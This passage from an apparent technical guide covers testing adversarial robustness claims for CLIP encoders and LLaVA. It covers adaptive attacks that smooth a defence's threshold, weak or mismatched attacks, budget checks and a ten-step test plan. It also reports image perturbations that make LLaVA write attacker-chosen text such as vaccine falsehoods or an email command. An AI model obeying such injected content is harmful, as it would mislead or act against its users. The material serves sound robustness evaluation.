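ATAC becomes more accurate when the attacker is allowed to change each colour value by up to half its range. This is the clearest warning sign in the table, and a tester can find it without knowing anything about the defence.

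The main obstacle for an adaptive attack is the threshold, which switches the correction on or off and so has no useful gradient. Su and Balogh replace the switch with a smooth one,

g = 1 / (1 + exp(−40(τ − 0.85))),

and add 7g·d̄ to the embedding. At τ = 0.80 the correction applies at 12% of its strength, and at τ = 0.90 at 88%, so PGD can follow the gradient through the whole defence. The stronger of their two attacks raises τ on purpose, which makes sure the correction takes place, and looks for an image that the correction itself sends to a wrong label.

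Su and Balogh built similar attacks for TTC, whose accuracy fell from 16.5% to 1.3%. Xing and colleagues had sketched such an attack, approximating the counterattack by a single gradient step, but gave no results for it. The two accuracies aren't strictly comparable, because Su and Balogh list a counterattack budget of 2/255 for this test and 4/255 elsewhere, but the difference in budget would need to have a very large effect to explain the drop.

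Su and Balogh call ATAC's remaining robustness nontrivial. On the same six datasets, the TeCoA and PMG-AFT encoders in their comparison average 6.8% and 7.6% accuracy under ordinary PGD, so ATAC's 7.2% is about the same, although its clean accuracy is much higher. Those two encoders are also weak baselines, which Xing and colleagues trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with small pictures. The FARE encoder from the same set of baselines averages 4.1% at 4/255, while Schlarmann and colleagues' FARE encoder of the same size, trained on full ImageNet, averages 21.9%, though on different datasets.

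The 7.2% is itself an upper limit. The defence's designers wrote the adaptive attack, which takes only ten steps. The reported results are multiples of 1/240, which suggests 240 images per dataset, few enough to make a longer attack practical.

### Attacks that are too weak

Schlarmann and colleagues compared an older attack on OpenFlamingo's captions with their own series of attacks, both at 2/255. They scored the captions with CIDEr, where a lower score means a more successful attack.

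| Attack | Original CLIP encoder | FARE encoder, trained at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Older attack | 5.7 | 67.9 |
| Series of attacks | 1.3 | 30.4 |

Either attack looks sufficient on the original encoder, but the older one misses more than half of the damage on the FARE encoder. The older attack also takes about five hours, compared with 40 minutes for the newer one, because it uses as much computation on easy images as on hard ones.

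The number of steps matters most when the goal is hard. Schlarmann and colleagues made ordinary LLaVA write their chosen sentence in 59.3% of trials with 500 steps at 2/255, and in 100% with 10,000 steps. At 500 steps, the rate varied by sentence, from 7 of 25 pictures for a command to send an email to 25 of 25 for an insult. A tester who stopped there would have concluded that an undefended model resisted about 40% of attacks. Testers can detect this problem by running ten times as many steps and checking whether the success rate changes.

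The choice of loss can hide just as much of an encoder's vulnerability. The untargeted DLR loss, which Mao and colleagues used, pushes an image only towards whichever wrong class currently scores highest. If that fails, the attack may never try another class. The targeted version tries nine classes and takes nine times as much compute, but a tester can save most of that by running it only on images where the cross-entropy attack failed.

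The results of two attacks can also contradict each other. If one attack includes everything another does, it should do at least as much harm. Cui and colleagues tested eight fine-tuned versions of CLIP on Flickr30K retrieval, changing the caption alone with BERT-Attack or both caption and image with Co-Attack. All eight scored higher against Co-Attack, in both directions of retrieval. TRAG, for instance, averaged 61.8% on caption retrieval under Co-Attack but 54.2% under BERT-Attack. Altering the image as well can't make an encoder more robust, so the lower figure is the one to quote. Co-Attack was probably badly matched to these encoders, or ran with different settings.

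Adversarial examples transferred from another model are even weaker. LLaVA with a FARE encoder had a CIDEr score of 108.8 on images perturbed by up to 4/255 to attack OpenFlamingo with the original CLIP encoder. That is no worse than its score of 102.4 on clean images, though the clean score comes from a larger set. A direct attack on LLaVA with the FARE encoder lowered its score to 40.9.

### Budgets and prompts that don't match the claim

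An attack with a stated budget of 4/255 may use less. Two PGD steps of 1/255 from the original image can change each pixel by at most 2/255, whatever limit the code enforces. A budget applied after CLIP's preprocessing shrinks to about a quarter of its stated size. Results reported as "CIFAR-10 at 4/255" may also come from attacks at different resolutions. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked the images at their original 32×32 pixels, while Xing and colleagues put every dataset through CLIP's preprocessing first, and note that this choice significantly affects fine-tuned encoders on datasets of small images.

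The saved images can be used to check whether the attack had the perturbation limit the paper claims. Subtracting the original image from the attacked one, with colour values on the 0–255 scale, gives the change in each value. If the claimed limit is 4/255, the largest change in either direction should be exactly 4, and after a PGD attack a good share of the values should have changed by 4 or close to it. A maximum of 1 or 2 means the attacker was held to a smaller limit than the paper claims, and a maximum of 5 means the limit was larger.

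The wording of the prompts also affects whether an attack succeeds, which is easy to overlook. The line from the text embedding of "a photo of a dog" to that of "a photo of a cat" changes direction slightly when the prompts are reworded, so an attack built for one wording may fail on another. Suppose a dog photograph's similarity to the dog prompt is 0.05 higher than its similarity to the cat prompt. An attack that moves the image embedding straight along this line and shifts the gap by 0.06 changes the label to "cat". If the line for a second wording is equally long but has a cosine of 0.7 with the first, the same attack shifts the gap there by only 0.042. With the same starting gap of 0.05, the label is still "dog".

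SAFT, the method in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, uses a whole set of generated descriptions for each class when it makes its training examples. The same idea improves a test and needs hardly any extra computing, because for scaled embeddings the average cosine with m descriptions is

(1/m) Σᵢ u·tᵢ = u · (1/m) Σᵢ tᵢ.

The attack can therefore replace each class's description with the average vector. It should also be run against the exact prompts the user will give the encoder, since an attack on the average of many wordings may miss a weakness in one of them.

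### Making LLaVA write a chosen sentence

Schlarmann and colleagues also tested whether a robust encoder protects a vision-language model that was never retrained to use it. They put each encoder into LLaVA and repeated the 10,000-step attack, using 25 pictures for each of the same six texts. The texts include false claims about vaccines, advice to sell stocks and a link to a website. An attack counted as successful only if LLaVA's answer contained the exact text.

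| Encoder in LLaVA | Success at 2/255 | Success at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100% | 100% |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 0% | 3.3% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 0% | 2.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 0% | 0% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 0% | 0% |

The difference between the original and the robust encoders is far too large to be chance, but the 0% success rate is a less certain estimate. If the 150 trials were independent, a true success rate above 2% would produce no successes less than one time in twenty. Each text had only 25 trials, so the result for any single text is compatible with a true rate of up to 11%. An attacker can also choose texts other than the six tested. Even if the attack worked for 39% of all possible texts, six chosen at random would miss all of those about one time in twenty.

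A better attack might succeed more often than these results show. The test also has no positive control for the encoders trained at 4/255, meaning a condition in which the attack is expected to succeed. The encoders trained at 2/255 failed 5 and 3 times out of 150 when the attacker had twice the training budget. The natural next test is to attack the others at 8/255, then keep raising the budget until the attack succeeds. If it never does, the attack is probably faulty.

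The robust encoder makes it much harder for an attacker to choose LLaVA's answer, but only somewhat harder to make it wrong. Even when targeted attacks succeed 0% of the time, LLaVA can still misdescribe attacked pictures. With the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, an untargeted attack at 4/255 cut LLaVA's accuracy on VQAv2 from 68.3% to 30.5%.

Later figures for LLaVA vary between research groups. For LLaVA with a FARE encoder trained and attacked at 2/255, Schlarmann and colleagues report a COCO caption score of 53.6, while Cui and colleagues report 70.1 for FARE and 73.5 for TRAG. The two groups' FARE scores differ by 16.5 points, far more than the 3.4 points between FARE and TRAG, so scores from different papers can't be used to rank these encoders.

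### A test plan for one encoder

The FARE encoder trained at 4/255 is a good example because its weights are public and it needs no extra processing to classify images. A test would check its claimed ImageNet accuracy, which is 70.4% on clean images, 52.4% under attack at 2/255 and 33.3% under attack at 4/255.

The test uses the same 1,000 random images from ImageNet's validation set at every step, along with the published prompts. It resizes the images to 224×224 before the attack and runs entirely in single precision. The budget ε applies to colour values between 0 and 1, and is 2/255 unless the table gives another value.

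| Step | Settings | Result that should raise suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clean accuracy | no attack | more than 3 points from 70.4%: different prompts or preprocessing |
| 2. Check of the code | 100 steps of PGD on the original ViT-L/14 | more than 1% accuracy left |
| 3. Random noise | 100 draws per image, each value moved by +ε or −ε | noise fools the encoder on images that survive step 4 |
| 4. More and more steps | FGSM, then PGD with 10, 100 and 1,000 steps of 0.5/255 | FGSM does better than PGD, or accuracy still drops by over a point after 100 steps |
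| 5. Main attack | APGD with cross-entropy, then targeted DLR with nine targets, 100 iterations each | below 48% or above 57%; or PGD alone gives a lower figure |
| 6. No gradients | Square Attack with 5,000 queries; examples transferred from the original CLIP and a TeCoA encoder | more than a handful of survivors of step 5 fail |
| 7. Larger budgets | step 5 at 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64/255 | accuracy levels off above zero, or rises |
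| 8. No labels | push-away on the embedding, random start, 100 steps | the distance is zero after the first step, or many survivors of step 5 fail |
| 9. Other prompts | step 5 against one template, the published average and a set of generated descriptions | accuracy differs by several points between them |
| 10. Saved files | classify the stored 8-bit images again | any value has moved by more than 2 colour steps, or accuracy rises |

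The range in step 5 allows for sampling error. The new result and the published figure each come from 1,000 images, so near 52% each has a margin of about 3 points either way. Two correctly run tests could therefore differ by about 4.4 points. A result below 48% suggests that the new attack is stronger than the published one and that the published figure may overstate the encoder's robustness. If the result is above 57%, the new attack is probably too weak.

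Step 5 takes up to 1,000 gradients per image, 100 for cross-entropy and 900 for the nine targets. If the cross-entropy attack fools the encoder on 450 of the 1,000 images, counting those it got wrong from the start, the targeted attack only has to be run on the other 550. The total then falls from 1,000,000 gradients to 595,000.

A defence like TTC or ATAC needs one more attack between steps 5 and 6, against the complete system. The tester includes every part of the defence in the attack's forward pass, replaces on/off switches with smooth approximations, and averages the gradient over any random choices. If the system is more accurate under this attack than under one that ignores the defence, the attack is faulty, because an attacker who knows the defence can't do worse than one who doesn't.

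The final figure counts an image as robust only if it survives every attack at the stated budget, under every set of prompts the claim covers. In a made-up example, the encoder classifies 704 of 1,000 images correctly without an attack. Of these, 545 survive the cross-entropy attack, 524 also survive the targeted loss, 522 also survive Square Attack and the transferred examples, and 497 also keep the right label under the other prompts. The encoder's robust accuracy at 2/255 is then at most 49.7% on these images. A figure of 52.4% would be correct only with the published prompts and against the published attack.
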